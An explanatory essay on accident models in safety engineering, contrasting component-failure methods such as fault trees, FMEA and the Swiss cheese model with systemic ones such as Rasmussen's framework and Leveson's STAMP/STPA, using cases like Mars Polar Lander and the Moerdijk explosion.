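# Component-failure and systemic accident models in safety science and AI safety

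## What an accident model is, and the case for tracing accidents to failed parts

An accident model is a theory of how accidents happen and which factors lead to them. Everyone who investigates accidents or tries to prevent them uses one, often without noticing. An investigator who assumes that careless operators cause accidents will look closely at what the operators did and will usually find fault with it. Leveson, a safety engineer for four decades, argues in *Safety III* (2020) that people's beliefs about causes determine what they look for after a loss and what they try to prevent.

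Most accident models belong to one of two families. A component-failure model explains a loss as a chain of events in which parts, barriers or people failed. A systemic model explains it by interactions and weak control across a whole system, whether or not any part failed. Writers on AI safety have borrowed this division. Hendrycks's 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, classifies Swiss cheese, bow ties and fault trees (all explained below) as component-failure models and treats systemic models separately. The component-failure family is older, and even Leveson, who wants to replace it, describes it as almost universal in engineering.

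In this field, a part fails when it does not do what its designers intended under the conditions they intended it for. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes "failure" from the broader term "fault". A relay that stays open when a voltage reaches it has failed. If it instead closes at the wrong moment because something upstream sent it a signal, it has not failed, but its state is still a fault and can wreck the circuit.

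Reliability is the probability that a part or system does its job for a stated time under stated conditions. Safety instead concerns hazards, the states or sources of danger that can lead to a loss. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide for aircraft designers, illustrates the difference with a leaking fuel line. A reliability analyst checks whether the leak makes the engine run out of tolerance. A safety analyst must also consider fire, uneven thrust, lost range and the effects on whatever else the engine was driving. An even broader analysis covers the whole sociotechnical system, which means a technology together with the people, organisations and rules involved in designing, running and overseeing it.

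### From dominoes to Swiss cheese

In its simplest form, a component-failure model is a chain of events, each causing the next. Leveson gives the example of a steel tank. Moisture gets in and corrodes the metal, which weakens until it can no longer withstand the operating pressure. The tank ruptures, and fragments hit someone. An engineer can break the chain by removing an event, such as by using a desiccant to keep the moisture out, or by putting a barrier between two events, such as a screen around the tank to catch the fragments.

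Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company and focused mostly on injuries to workers, drew the chain as five dominoes in a model that Leveson dates to 1931. The dominoes are, in order: the worker's ancestry and social environment, personal fault, an unsafe act or condition, the accident, and the injury. Heinrich advised removing the middle domino, the unsafe act or condition. The model fit his existing belief that people caused most accidents.

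Engineers of complicated hardware needed more detail. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list every part, every way it can fail, and what each failure does to the system. The method dates back at least to the Apollo programme, when NASA relied on it. Many accounts trace it to a US military procedure of 1949, but the cover of the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) lists no predecessor older than 1974.

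Stamatelatos and colleagues show why the listing is useful with an example of two amplifiers wired in parallel, each with a failure probability of 0.001. If any failure of either amplifier disabled the system, the system's failure probability could be as high as 0.002. But 90% of failures leave the amplifier "open", and the other amplifier then keeps working. Counting only the remaining 10% lowers the figure to 0.0002. However, FMEA considers faults one at a time, so an analyst can miss two failures that are dangerous only in combination.

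Fault tree analysis starts from a loss and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the technique to study how the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile could cause a launch that nobody had ordered. EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Fault tree analysis (FTA)* credits H.A. Watson of Bell. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* (1963) cites a Bell report of 15 September 1962 as the source of the idea. The US nuclear regulator had a course on system safety and reliability running by 1975, according to *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the manual that grew out of the course. Nuclear companies took up this kind of analysis after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

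A bow tie diagram joins the two directions. The knot is the moment when people lose control of a hazard, such as when gas is released. Causes fan out to the left, with barriers meant to prevent the release, and consequences fan out to the right, with barriers meant to limit them. It is uncertain who drew the first bow tie diagram. Process plants also use the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team reviews what would happen if each process condition deviated from its intended value. Leveson considers this a somewhat more general approach, since a deviation need not be a failure.

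James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, extended accident analysis to managers' decisions. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) separated active failures from latent ones. Active failures are the errors and violations of pilots, train drivers or control-room staff, and their harm is immediate. Latent failures are decisions, typically by designers, managers or regulators, whose harm can lie dormant for a long time until a local event triggers it. He drew the layers of an organisation, from senior decision makers to the last physical defences, as planes one behind another, and argued that an accident needs a "trajectory of opportunity" through all of them. This is now called the Swiss cheese model, in which each defence is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up.

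One of his cases was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized. The active failure was an oversight by an overworked and undermanned crew. Strong pressure from management to meet a tight docking schedule at Dover contributed to the oversight.

Reason also cited an industry body's review of 180 significant events at nuclear plants. Of the 387 root causes, 52% were problems of human performance and 33% were design deficiencies, but he attributed only about 8% to the operators. That figure matches the share that the reviewers classed as failure to follow procedures (16% of the 52%). If he derived it that way, he attributed every mistake that came from poor training or miscommunication to the organisation, and a stricter reader could attribute more to the operators. Even so, most of the causes on the list arose some way from the control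 panel. Leveson thinks the Swiss cheese model is still a chain-of-events model, only drawn differently, but this is disputed.

### A worked fault tree

In one example, a pressure vessel can burst in two ways. A weld may fail, with a probability of 0.001 in any year. Or the controller may let the pressure climb (0.01 in a year) and the relief valve, which should open to vent the vessel, may be stuck shut (0.02 each time it has to open). The analyst writes the loss, "vessel bursts", at the top of the fault tree and puts an OR gate beneath it, because either route is enough. One branch leads to the weld. The other leads to an AND gate joining the controller and the relief valve, because both have to fail.

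If the failures are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more likely, their probabilities multiply through an AND gate. The second route has a probability of 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. Through an OR gate, small probabilities approximately add. (The exact total is lower by the chance of both routes occurring, which here is two in ten million.) The total is 0.001 + 0.0002 = 0.0012, or about one burst in 830 years of operation.

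A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is just enough to cause the loss. This tree has two: failure of the weld alone, and failure of both the controller and the valve. The weld accounts for five-sixths of the risk, so an engineer with money for one improvement should probably spend it there.

Now suppose that the same technician services both devices and has a 0.005 probability each year of making a mistake that disables both. This mistake is a third cut set, with a single member, and it raises the total to 0.0062 a year, or about one burst in 160 years.

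| Route to a burst | Probability per year | Share of risk, first tree | Share of risk, second tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld fails | 0.001 | 83% | 16% |
| Controller and relief valve fail separately | 0.0002 | 17% | 3% |
| Maintenance fault disables both | 0.005 | left out | 81% |
| Total | | 0.0012 | 0.0062 |

Both trees describe the same vessel, but the first answer was about five times too low because the analyst multiplied 0.01 by 0.02, which is valid only if the two failures are independent. The best repair also differs between the trees. In the first tree, a second relief valve would nearly eliminate the second route. But if the same technician services it in the same way, it would lower the true total only from 0.0062 to 0.0060, while halving the rate of maintenance mistakes would lower it to 0.0037.

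Practitioners, not just their critics, recognize this problem. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of three redundant components, each with a failure probability of one in a thousand. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail together is one in a billion. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that takes out all three, the probability is one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times as high.

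The most common way to allow for this is the beta-factor model, where β is the fraction of a component's failure rate that comes from shared causes. In the example β is 0.01, and the analyst adds β × 0.001 to the tree as a separate event. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise adding such a term wherever identical active components back each other up, and then checking how much the total changes when the term does. A human error that can disable two or more parts goes into the tree explicitly, as the technician's did above. These methods don't identify which shared causes exist, so someone has to suspect an error like the technician's or have records of similar mistakes at similar plants.

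### What the models offer their users

Component-failure models are appealing because they help people decide what to fix. Boeing described the advantage as the difference between a calculated risk and a gamble. With a number for each cut set, an engineer can rank the causes, estimate the cost of repairs and calculate how much another layer of redundancy would reduce the risk. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that often only 10% to 20% of the basic events in a tree contribute significantly to the risk, and that in some applications analysts have cut the resources spent on safety by as much as 40% without making the loss more likely. These are practitioners' accounts of their own work, not controlled comparisons, but the first is plausible, since one of the four events in the vessel example above accounts for 81% of the risk.

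People also agree more easily on what counts as a failure than on what counts as a success. They can argue for years about whether an aircraft's range, speed and payload make it a success, but nobody disputes that a crash is a failure. The list of losses worth analysing tends to be short, too. For example, three fault trees covered the whole Minuteman system.

Perhaps the most underrated advantage of tracing accidents to failed parts is that the analysis is easier to audit. Under Boeing's Minuteman plan, each contractor built the fault trees for its own equipment and handed them over with the supporting failure data. An integrating contractor checked that the pieces fitted together, and everyone met monthly. A reviewer who doubts the final figure can find the gate or failure rate that looks wrong. A finding that a company has a weak safety culture may well be true, but it gives a reviewer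 much less to check.

The models work best for hardware that has been tested or used before. According to Boeing, most of the input to an aircraft fault tree consists of small component failures, and laboratories can test small components by the hundred. The best data come from the operating history of similar systems. But failure rates vary with stress, which makes them harder to estimate. An engine, for example, fails more often at full power than at idle. Boeing also acknowledged that quantifying what a crew can do had been slow and sometimes painful.

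Fault trees can also include events in which no part breaks. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a drawbridge that opens without warning because its attendant gave the command at the wrong time. The bridge worked as designed, but the event still belongs in the tree as a fault because the attendant is part of the system.

Early in NASA's Apollo program, someone calculated the probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back, and the answer was unacceptably low. In response, NASA gave up such calculations and relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods. It resumed the calculations only after losing the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

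### What the method takes for granted

A fault tree works only if the system can be divided into separate components. Each component must be either failed or working, and the failure rate measured on the test bench must still hold inside the system. A valve that opens halfway doesn't fit neatly into either state. Boeing's Minuteman plan stated similar assumptions as ground rules. It assumed that failures occur at random, and it started the analysis from the system as designed, properly connected and properly operated. An analysis that starts there misses flaws in the design itself, unless an analyst happens to notice them while drawing the tree.

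Causes also have to be direct. Stamatelatos and colleagues tell analysts to "think small" and write down, at each step, only the immediate causes that are necessary and sufficient for the event above. If no water comes out of a tap, then either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it, and the analyst gets to the water company several steps later. This stops people from skipping a cause, but it leaves little room for a condition, such as the ferry company's docking schedule, that makes many failures somewhat more likely without being sufficient for any of them.

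Feedback causes a related problem. The shuttle's orbiter sent control signals to the main engines, which sent signals back, so a fault tree that followed both lines would trace the orbiter's failure back to itself. Analysts therefore cut the loop and count only the internal failures of each side. They also mostly leave out errors of commission, in which a person does something wrong rather than failing to do something right, because nobody can list every wrong action a person might take or say how likely each one is.

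Tracing failures back to their causes has to stop somewhere. Designers have a workable rule, which is to stop where the failure data run out. A valve has more than a hundred parts, and Stamatelatos and colleagues have seen more fault trees go too deep than not deep enough ("too much detail, too much uncertainty"). Investigators have no such rule, and Leveson argues that their search for a "root cause" ends wherever it becomes hard to go further or a repair looks easy, often at an operator. She explains this partly with a point from the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, that it is difficult to trace a cause back through a person to whatever made that person err. Reason's latent failures move the stopping point back to managers and regulators, but their bad decisions presumably had causes too.

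## The case for treating accidents as a loss of control across the whole system

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will produce accidents however carefully people run them. These technologies combine interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, with tight coupling, where a disturbance spreads quickly and there is little slack for stopping it. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity. Researchers at Berkeley were more hopeful after studying "high-reliability" organisations, which handle dangerous technology with few accidents. As Rasmussen recounts in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), they went along on long missions and found that aircraft carrier crews switched between three forms of organisation: one based on formal rank, a high-tempo one in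 which people's jobs overlapped heavily, and one for emergencies. They credited the crews' reliability to constant learning, which the navy's rapid staff turnover helped. Good organisation can evidently keep accidents rare, but Perrow could still be right that they will eventually happen.

### Rasmussen and the migration toward danger

Rasmussen began by designing control and safety systems for industrial plants at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. Studying accident records led his group to look at the operators, then at the people who planned the operators' work, then at managers and finally at lawmakers. He put them all in one diagram, with government at the top, followed by regulators and industry associations, the company, its management, its staff and, at the bottom, the hazardous process itself. Laws, policies and plans pass down the levels, while reports and reviews pass up. On this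 view, safety is a control problem, and all these levels together act as the controller.

The levels change at different speeds, with technology fastest, then management, then legislation. US regulators typically took six to ten years to write adequate detailed rules for a risk. Researchers also tend to study one level each, so an expert on management may compare dozens of companies without considering how their plants could harm people nearby. Rasmussen wanted studies that followed one kind of hazard through every level.

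Rasmussen's best-known idea is about how work changes over time. He pictured people at work as moving around in a space with three edges. Beyond one edge the company goes bankrupt, beyond another the workload is more than people will accept, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs, which he compared to the random jostling of gas molecules. Workers notice which variations take less effort, and managers reward the ones that cost less. Both pressures push work away from the first two edges and toward the third. A safety campaign pushes back, but only for as long as someone keeps it up. Work can become unsafe in this way without anyone being careless or malicious.

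Layered defences make the drift hard to see. Suppose a plant has three barriers against a gas release and someone bypasses one to save time. Production continues and nothing visible happens. A second department may then relax another barrier without knowing about the first bypass. How far each person can safely relax a barrier depends on what everyone else has already done, and nobody knows all of it. Rasmussen concluded that such defences are likely to degenerate systematically under cost pressure. In fault-tree terms, cost pressure is a shared cause, like the technician's mistake in the pressure-vessel example, but it is harder to spot because it can weaken barriers that have no part, supplier or technician in common.

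Rasmussen applied this to the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, and his diagram of the causes has more branches than Reason's account of the same ferry. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers all reduced the ship's stability. The company had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different docking procedure, and the crew worked under time pressure and standing orders that encouraged unsafe shortcuts. Different people made these decisions in ship design, harbour design, cargo, passenger management, scheduling and vessel operation, each trying to keep costs down locally. They very likely could not see that their decisions were dangerous in combination, though an analyst can easily see it afterwards.

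He concluded from cases like this that if an extra safety measure had removed the particular "root cause", another cause would very likely have triggered the accident at another time. No single accident can prove this, because it is a claim about what would have happened. The best support comes from Bhopal, where a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in 1984 caused the worst industrial accident in history. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), notes that the plant had had a similar but much milder leak the year before. The company had by then cut staff, postponed maintenance and stopped refrigeration, so many different slips could have set off the disaster. The claim is weaker where one cause dominates. In the pressure-vessel example, eliminating the maintenance mistake would prevent most of the bursts.

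To record causes at every level, Rasmussen and his colleague Inge Svedung developed the AcciMap. Their example is a road tanker that went into a ditch and spilled oil into a drinking-water reservoir. At the bottom of the map are the boulder at the roadside and the ruptured tank. Above them are the snowfall, the driver's speed and another truck blocking the road. Higher still, the map includes the haulage company's schedules, the local road-maintenance budget and national transport policy. Lines connect each decision to its effects below, so a reader can see how a budget helped to put a tanker on a bad road. (The Zeebrugge diagram is an ordinary causal tree, not an AcciMap.)

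Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would solve the problem, because people tend to use them up. Studies found, for example, that drivers with anti-lock brakes adapted their driving in ways that offset the benefit. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it. For well-structured plants, he thought conventional risk analysis could locate the boundary, since the assumptions behind the calculation are the conditions operators have to maintain. He believed most of the recent major accidents had happened because companies under competitive pressure operated outside those assumptions. For less structured work, finding the boundary was still a research problem.

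Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, later developed the migration idea in *Drift into Failure* (2011). Dekker emphasises that each step in the drift is small and looks normal compared with the one before it, so people inside the organisation have no obvious moment to object.

### Leveson's control model

Leveson built on the upper levels of Rasmussen's framework but objected that the rest still described the physical accident as a chain of events and treated engineering design as something that happened beforehand. Her model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), extends the idea of control down to the hardware and software, and applies it to design as well as operation.

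Leveson objects to event chains partly because the analyst chooses how to link the events. In 1995, an American Airlines pilot approaching Cali, in Colombia, asked for clearance to use a radio beacon called Rozo and then typed "R" into the flight computer. The computer selected Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and turned the aircraft toward the mountains. These events are undisputed, but Leveson lists seven ways to connect the request to the typing error. For instance, the crew skipped a check, the chart labelled Rozo "R" while the computer required all four letters, and no international standard existed for such databases. Each is enough to explain the sequence, so an investigator who picks only one has largely chosen what to blame. An analyst could include all seven in a diagram of events, but would first have to think to look for them.

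Her other main objection is that an accident can happen when every part works. A computer at a chemical reactor in England controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. Its programmers had been told to make it leave the controls as they were and sound an alarm if any fault occurred. The computer did this when a gearbox signalled that it was low on oil. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the cooling water had only begun to increase. Because the water stayed at a low flow, the reactor overheated and the relief valve discharged the contents into the air, which more reliable parts would not have prevented.

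STAMP therefore starts from constraints, which are limits on how the system may behave. In the reactor, water had to be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst began to flow, so the software should always have opened the water valve first. An accident occurs when the system fails to enforce a constraint, whether because a part breaks, something outside disturbs the process, or working parts interact badly.

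A control loop enforces each constraint. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, acts on a process and receives feedback about the result. To choose an action, the controller needs a process model, a picture of the process's current state and how it will respond. A thermostat's model may contain only one or two variables, while an air traffic controller's is far more complex. Even a competent controller can do something dangerous if the model is wrong. At Three Mile Island, operators commanded a valve to move and received a signal that it had. The valve had not moved, and the signal was wired to indicate only that power had reached it.

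The same loop describes managers and regulators. A regulator acts through rules and inspections, gets feedback from reports and accidents, and has a possibly outdated picture of what companies are doing.

This view also makes the difference between safety and reliability clearer. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but Leveson considers it meaningless to call a valve safe without knowing what plant it is in. Safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts interact in a particular setting.

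### Did anything fail on Mars Polar Lander?

Leveson's example from spaceflight is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe that was due to land in December 1999 and never made contact again. She writes that its components met their requirements and operated exactly as their designers planned. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the project, appointed a board to investigate. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) supports the claim that the components met their requirements better than the claim that they operated exactly as planned.

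Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor to detect the ground, so that the software could cut the engines quickly and stop the lander from tipping over. But when the legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres up, the jolt tended to set off a false signal lasting 5 to 33 milliseconds. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown if two readings in a row were positive, so any false signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to count. At 40 metres, the software started acting on touchdown signals, including any it had already recorded. It would have shut down the engines, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the intended 2.4.

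The board could not confirm this because the lander sent no data during its descent, but it had little doubt. In each of two later tests on the legs of a sister craft, at least one of the three legs produced a long enough false signal.

The engineers had anticipated the danger. According to JPL, the system-level requirements prohibited using the sensor data until the lander was near the ground, but engineers left this out of the separate software specification. The software apparently did what its own specification required, and the sensors behaved as they had in tests, so Leveson is right that the components met their written requirements. But the people who wrote the system requirements had intended the software to ignore early signals, and the board described the software as "not properly implemented". If failing means not doing what the designers intended, whether the software failed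 depends on which designers' intentions count, so "nothing failed" is too strong.

Her practical point still holds. A backup computer running the same code would have cut the engines too. Programmers fixed the fault for the next lander by adding a single line that reset the stored signal. The more interesting problem is why nobody had noticed that the line was missing. A leg test in June 1997 had revealed the false signals. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. A year after that, they tested the legs with the touchdown software running, but the sensors were wired incorrectly. Technicians fixed the wiring but did not repeat the deployment test. The project had about half the budget of NASA's previous Mars lander, and JPL's line managers saw almost none of the work.

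The case is also mixed evidence about the older methods. Before the landing, a JPL team drew up a fault tree that correctly identified a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of loss. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, then described the software's design and testing to the team, and the wrong feedback they got left them with no concerns.

### STPA and the explosion at Shell Moerdijk

STAMP is a theory, and engineers apply it through separate methods. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is for investigating an accident afterwards. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is for finding hazards beforehand, and Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), divides it into four steps:

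1. The people with a stake in the system agree on the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Analysts draw the control structure, with its controllers, control actions and feedback.
3. They go through the control actions and ask how each could be unsafe.
4. They work out scenarios in which a controller might take the unsafe action, or in which a safe command might not have its intended effect.

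For the third step, the *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, lists four ways an action can be unsafe: nobody takes it, someone takes it in the wrong circumstances, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or goes on too long.

The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, is an example. Operators were restarting a unit after a short stop to replace the catalyst pellets in its reactors. They warmed the reactors with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. It did react, producing gas and more heat. The four possibilities apply to controlling the heat as follows.

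| How the action can be unsafe | Example for the Moerdijk reactors |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | Nobody stops the heating when temperature and pressure rise dangerously |
| Someone takes it in the wrong circumstances | Operators increase the heat when the reactor is already too hot |
| Wrong time or order | Operators raise the heat before they have set the gas and liquid flows correctly |
| Stops too soon or goes on too long | Warming continues after the ethylbenzene has begun to react |

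The fourth step is to ask why trained people might do these things. At Moerdijk, the operators thought the reactor was warming up too slowly. Their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising, and the reactor had too few sensors to detect hotspots. They had come to expect alarms and pressure swings during a restart. The automatic control system was of little help because its designers had configured it for normal running.

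The protective equipment worked as designed but made matters worse. When the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, an automatic system closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, the stack that burns off waste gas. This also trapped the gas, and pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it. The reactor then exploded. According to Leveson, no physical control failed until the vessels gave way.

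She then turns to the managers, who relied on operators to notice anything strange and stop the process but had not trained them to start up the unit. The operators had written their own restart instructions without the experience to do so. No safety expert reviewed the instructions, which left out the nitrogen flow because both operators and designers thought it wasn't critical. The belief that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene had been correct for the original version, as tests had shown. The catalyst's composition then changed over the years and nobody tested it again, even though the new version had caused similar incidents at other Shell plants.

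The Dutch regulators at the top had limited resources and left companies to identify their own shortcomings. Their annual inspections confirmed that Shell had the right documents and included a few spot checks on whether anyone followed them. Rasmussen had seen merit in this style of regulation because it leaves the details to people who know the plant. But he also warned that no control system performs better than its measurements, and these inspectors mostly checked paperwork.

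Leveson calls the conditions at these upper levels systemic factors. The particular reaction at Moerdijk may never recur, but poor control over changes to a plant can contribute to many different accidents, so she expects the broadest gains from fixing it. Her account of the managers is partly guesswork because the Dutch Safety Board's investigation, which she worked from, gave no reason for some decisions, such as leaving the control system without an emergency stop for restarts. The table above is also easier to fill in after an explosion than before one. An STPA team that shared everyone's belief about the catalyst could have missed the reaction, just as a fault-tree analyst could. To address this, Leveson recommends writing down the assumptions behind a design and checking whether they still hold, which in this case would have meant watching for changes in the catalyst.

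Leveson calls STAMP a paradigm change, but she says it keeps and extends the older assumptions about accidents. Engineers still have to control component failures, and the scenarios in an STPA include blocked valves alongside design flaws and bad management decisions. But STAMP defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, instead of by the probability and severity of failures. An STPA of the pressure vessel should therefore also find the stuck relief valve, but it would not give a probability for comparing the valve with the weld.

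## Where the two views part, and what the comparative studies show

### Finding hazards that other methods miss

Leveson says that an STPA finds the hazards a fault tree would find, and more. Few people have tested this by applying several methods to the same system under controlled conditions. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA at the University of Stuttgart. They randomly split 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group analysed the control software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each, and no two groups used the same method on the same system. The students did not know the researchers' hypotheses. They had two hours of training in each method and two hours to apply it by listing safety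 requirements for the software.

| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA did better than the other two methods in the first column but took longer, and both differences were statistically significant. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

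The researchers call the first column "recall", which usually means the share of real hazards that a method finds. Here, each share is out of only the requirements that the three groups reported between them, and the three shares add up to 100%. If two groups had reported the same requirement and the researchers had counted it once in the total, the shares would have added up to more. So either no two groups reported the same requirement, which is hard to believe of teams studying the same train doors, or the researchers counted duplicates separately, in which case the column shows only that the STPA groups wrote the longest lists.

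The second column is closer to what Leveson claims, and there STPA only narrowly beats FMEA. The researchers took some of the categories from Leveson's own list of control flaws, which may have favoured her method. They did not score how serious each requirement was, and each method's figures come from only three reports by near-beginners. However, the STPA groups used almost all of their 120 minutes, so they might have found more with a longer session. They also reported about 10% more requirements per minute than the FMEA groups.

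HAZOP is harder for STPA to outperform than a fault tree is, because it examines deviations as well as failures. In 2022, Kamran Jamal and colleagues compared HAZOP with STPA at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team had analysed its carbon dioxide removal system and produced 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because the controls did not cut off a supply of seal gas when another unit, the methanator, shut down automatically. The HAZOP had missed this flaw. A team of STPA practitioners, unaware of the fire, then analysed the same system using only information from before the plant opened. They identified the causes and corrective actions that had emerged after the fire. Their team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time.

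Leveson considers this the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP so far, partly because many earlier ones tested HAZOP experts against people new to STPA. But it is not independent of STPA's developers, since its authors apparently include John Thomas, who wrote the *STPA Handbook* with her. A bigger problem is that the chosen plant's HAZOP had already missed the flaw that mattered, so STPA could only match or beat HAZOP on that flaw. A fair comparison would need plants chosen without regard to what their HAZOPs had missed.

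Leveson's account is also one-sided about the teams' other findings. She lists eleven kinds of problem that the HAZOP did not adequately consider, such as missing logic in the automatic controls and conflicting commands from different controllers. She says both teams found ordinary physical problems such as blocked valves, but she doesn't say how many of the 436 actions the STPA team would also have recommended.

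Two reports from the nuclear industry reached similar conclusions. Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, describes seminars and workshops in which 59 staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used STPA to find real flaws in control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. Because this was training with an expert on hand, it is weaker evidence than a blind trial. Teikari (2014), in a Finnish review of fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and STPA, also concluded that STPA had found faults in some systems that the older methods had missed.

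STPA very probably finds some hazards in software and automation that the older methods tend to miss. It is much less clear how often STPA misses hazards that the older methods would find, because most of these studies did not check for that.

### Whether two analysts agree

Leveson used the Cali example to argue that event chains are subjective. Systemic methods also require users to make choices, and researchers have begun to measure how consistent those choices are from one user to another.

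*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four existing analyses of the sinking of the *Sewol*, a South Korean ferry, two using AcciMap and two using STAMP. The causes in the two STAMP analyses overlapped by 65%, and those in the two AcciMaps by 38%. Between the two methods, the overlap was as low as 8%. With only two analyses per method, the gap between 65% and 38% could easily come from the analysts rather than the methods. The 8% is more worrying, because a company that wanted to know why the ferry sank would have got quite different lists of causes depending on the method. Some of that difference may be in vocabulary, since an AcciMap lists decisions and their consequences while a STAMP analysis lists failures of control. In an earlier version of the study, Filho and colleagues (2017) found that the recommendations reflected what each analyst focused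 on and knew about.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) describes a larger test, based on a 2018 collision in Arizona in which an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian. Thirty safety practitioners analysed the collision twice, four weeks apart. Each used AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, a newer method that organises causes around a network of tasks. The researchers measured agreement as a correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship, and treated 0.8 as strong.

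| Method | Same analyst, four weeks apart | Different analysts |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

The first column gives averages for all 30 people and the second gives medians for ten experienced ones, so small differences between the columns mean little. All six figures are well below 0.8, even though the task was much easier than a real investigation. Participants received a list of causes instead of having to find them, and had to place each one in the system, then either link it to others or classify it. For CAST, they also received a finished diagram of the control structure and had only 17 causes to place, compared with 37 for AcciMap, which may explain part of CAST's advantage.

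AcciMap's weakest step was drawing the links between causes. An analyst typically drew only 27% of the links that another analyst had drawn, and only 36% of the links they had drawn themselves a month before. Leveson criticises the same step in event chains, so the result partly supports her. Analysts seem to disagree about links whether these join events on a flight deck or decisions in a ministry. With CAST, they instead sort causes into failures of control and feedback, and they did this somewhat more consistently.

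The upper levels of a system may be especially hard to analyse consistently. The same article describes a study by Igene, Johnson and Long (2022) in which three teams drew AcciMaps of a healthcare incident. The teams agreed more about the people and physical processes directly involved than about organisational factors, and their maps had 15, 31 and 21 links. This inconsistency is a problem for systemic models because their main claimed advantage is that they reveal more about organisations.

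Even if analysts agreed with one another, they could all be wrong. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (2021), Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared newly trained practitioners' results with experts' analyses. The correlation was again weak to moderate for all three methods, though the experts' analyses are only a stand-in for the correct answer, which nobody has. They called for more evidence that systemic methods work before people rely on them with confidence.

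None of these studies included a fault tree or any other event-chain method, so they can't show which family is more subjective, but they do show that systemic methods still depend on the analyst's judgement. A company could reasonably respond by having several people analyse an accident separately and then compare their results. Thomas reports that small teams with varied backgrounds can reach consistent results with STPA. But a regulator that has to approve a reactor based on an STPA needs to know what determines the quality of the analysis and how to judge whether someone is competent to do one, and NRC staff wrote that they did not yet understand either well.

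### Is the Swiss cheese model really a chain of events?

The two families differ most clearly when the component-failure model is a fault tree, and much less clearly when it is Reason's Swiss cheese model. Leveson and Dekker both describe the Swiss cheese model as sequential, and its famous diagram, in which an arrow passes through one slice after another, makes it look that way.

Reason replied in 2006, in a paper with Erik Hollnagel and Jean Pariès. They wrote that the Swiss cheese model describes contributing factors from different levels of a system coming together, and that they never meant the order of the slices to represent a sequence in time. Later versions do not require an active failure by someone at the front line. Critics had also complained that the model doesn't explain what the holes are or how they line up, and the three answered that Reason had never intended it as a detailed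 method of analysis. Hollnagel had developed a systemic method of his own, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), for analysing how ordinary variation in work can combine into an accident, and by 2012 he was among the Swiss cheese model's critics.

Part of the dispute may come from people having different versions of the Swiss cheese model in mind, since a critic of the simplest version and a defender of the most detailed one can both be right. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace the model's history and count ten years between Reason's first model of organisational accidents and the Swiss cheese version, with many variants published in between.

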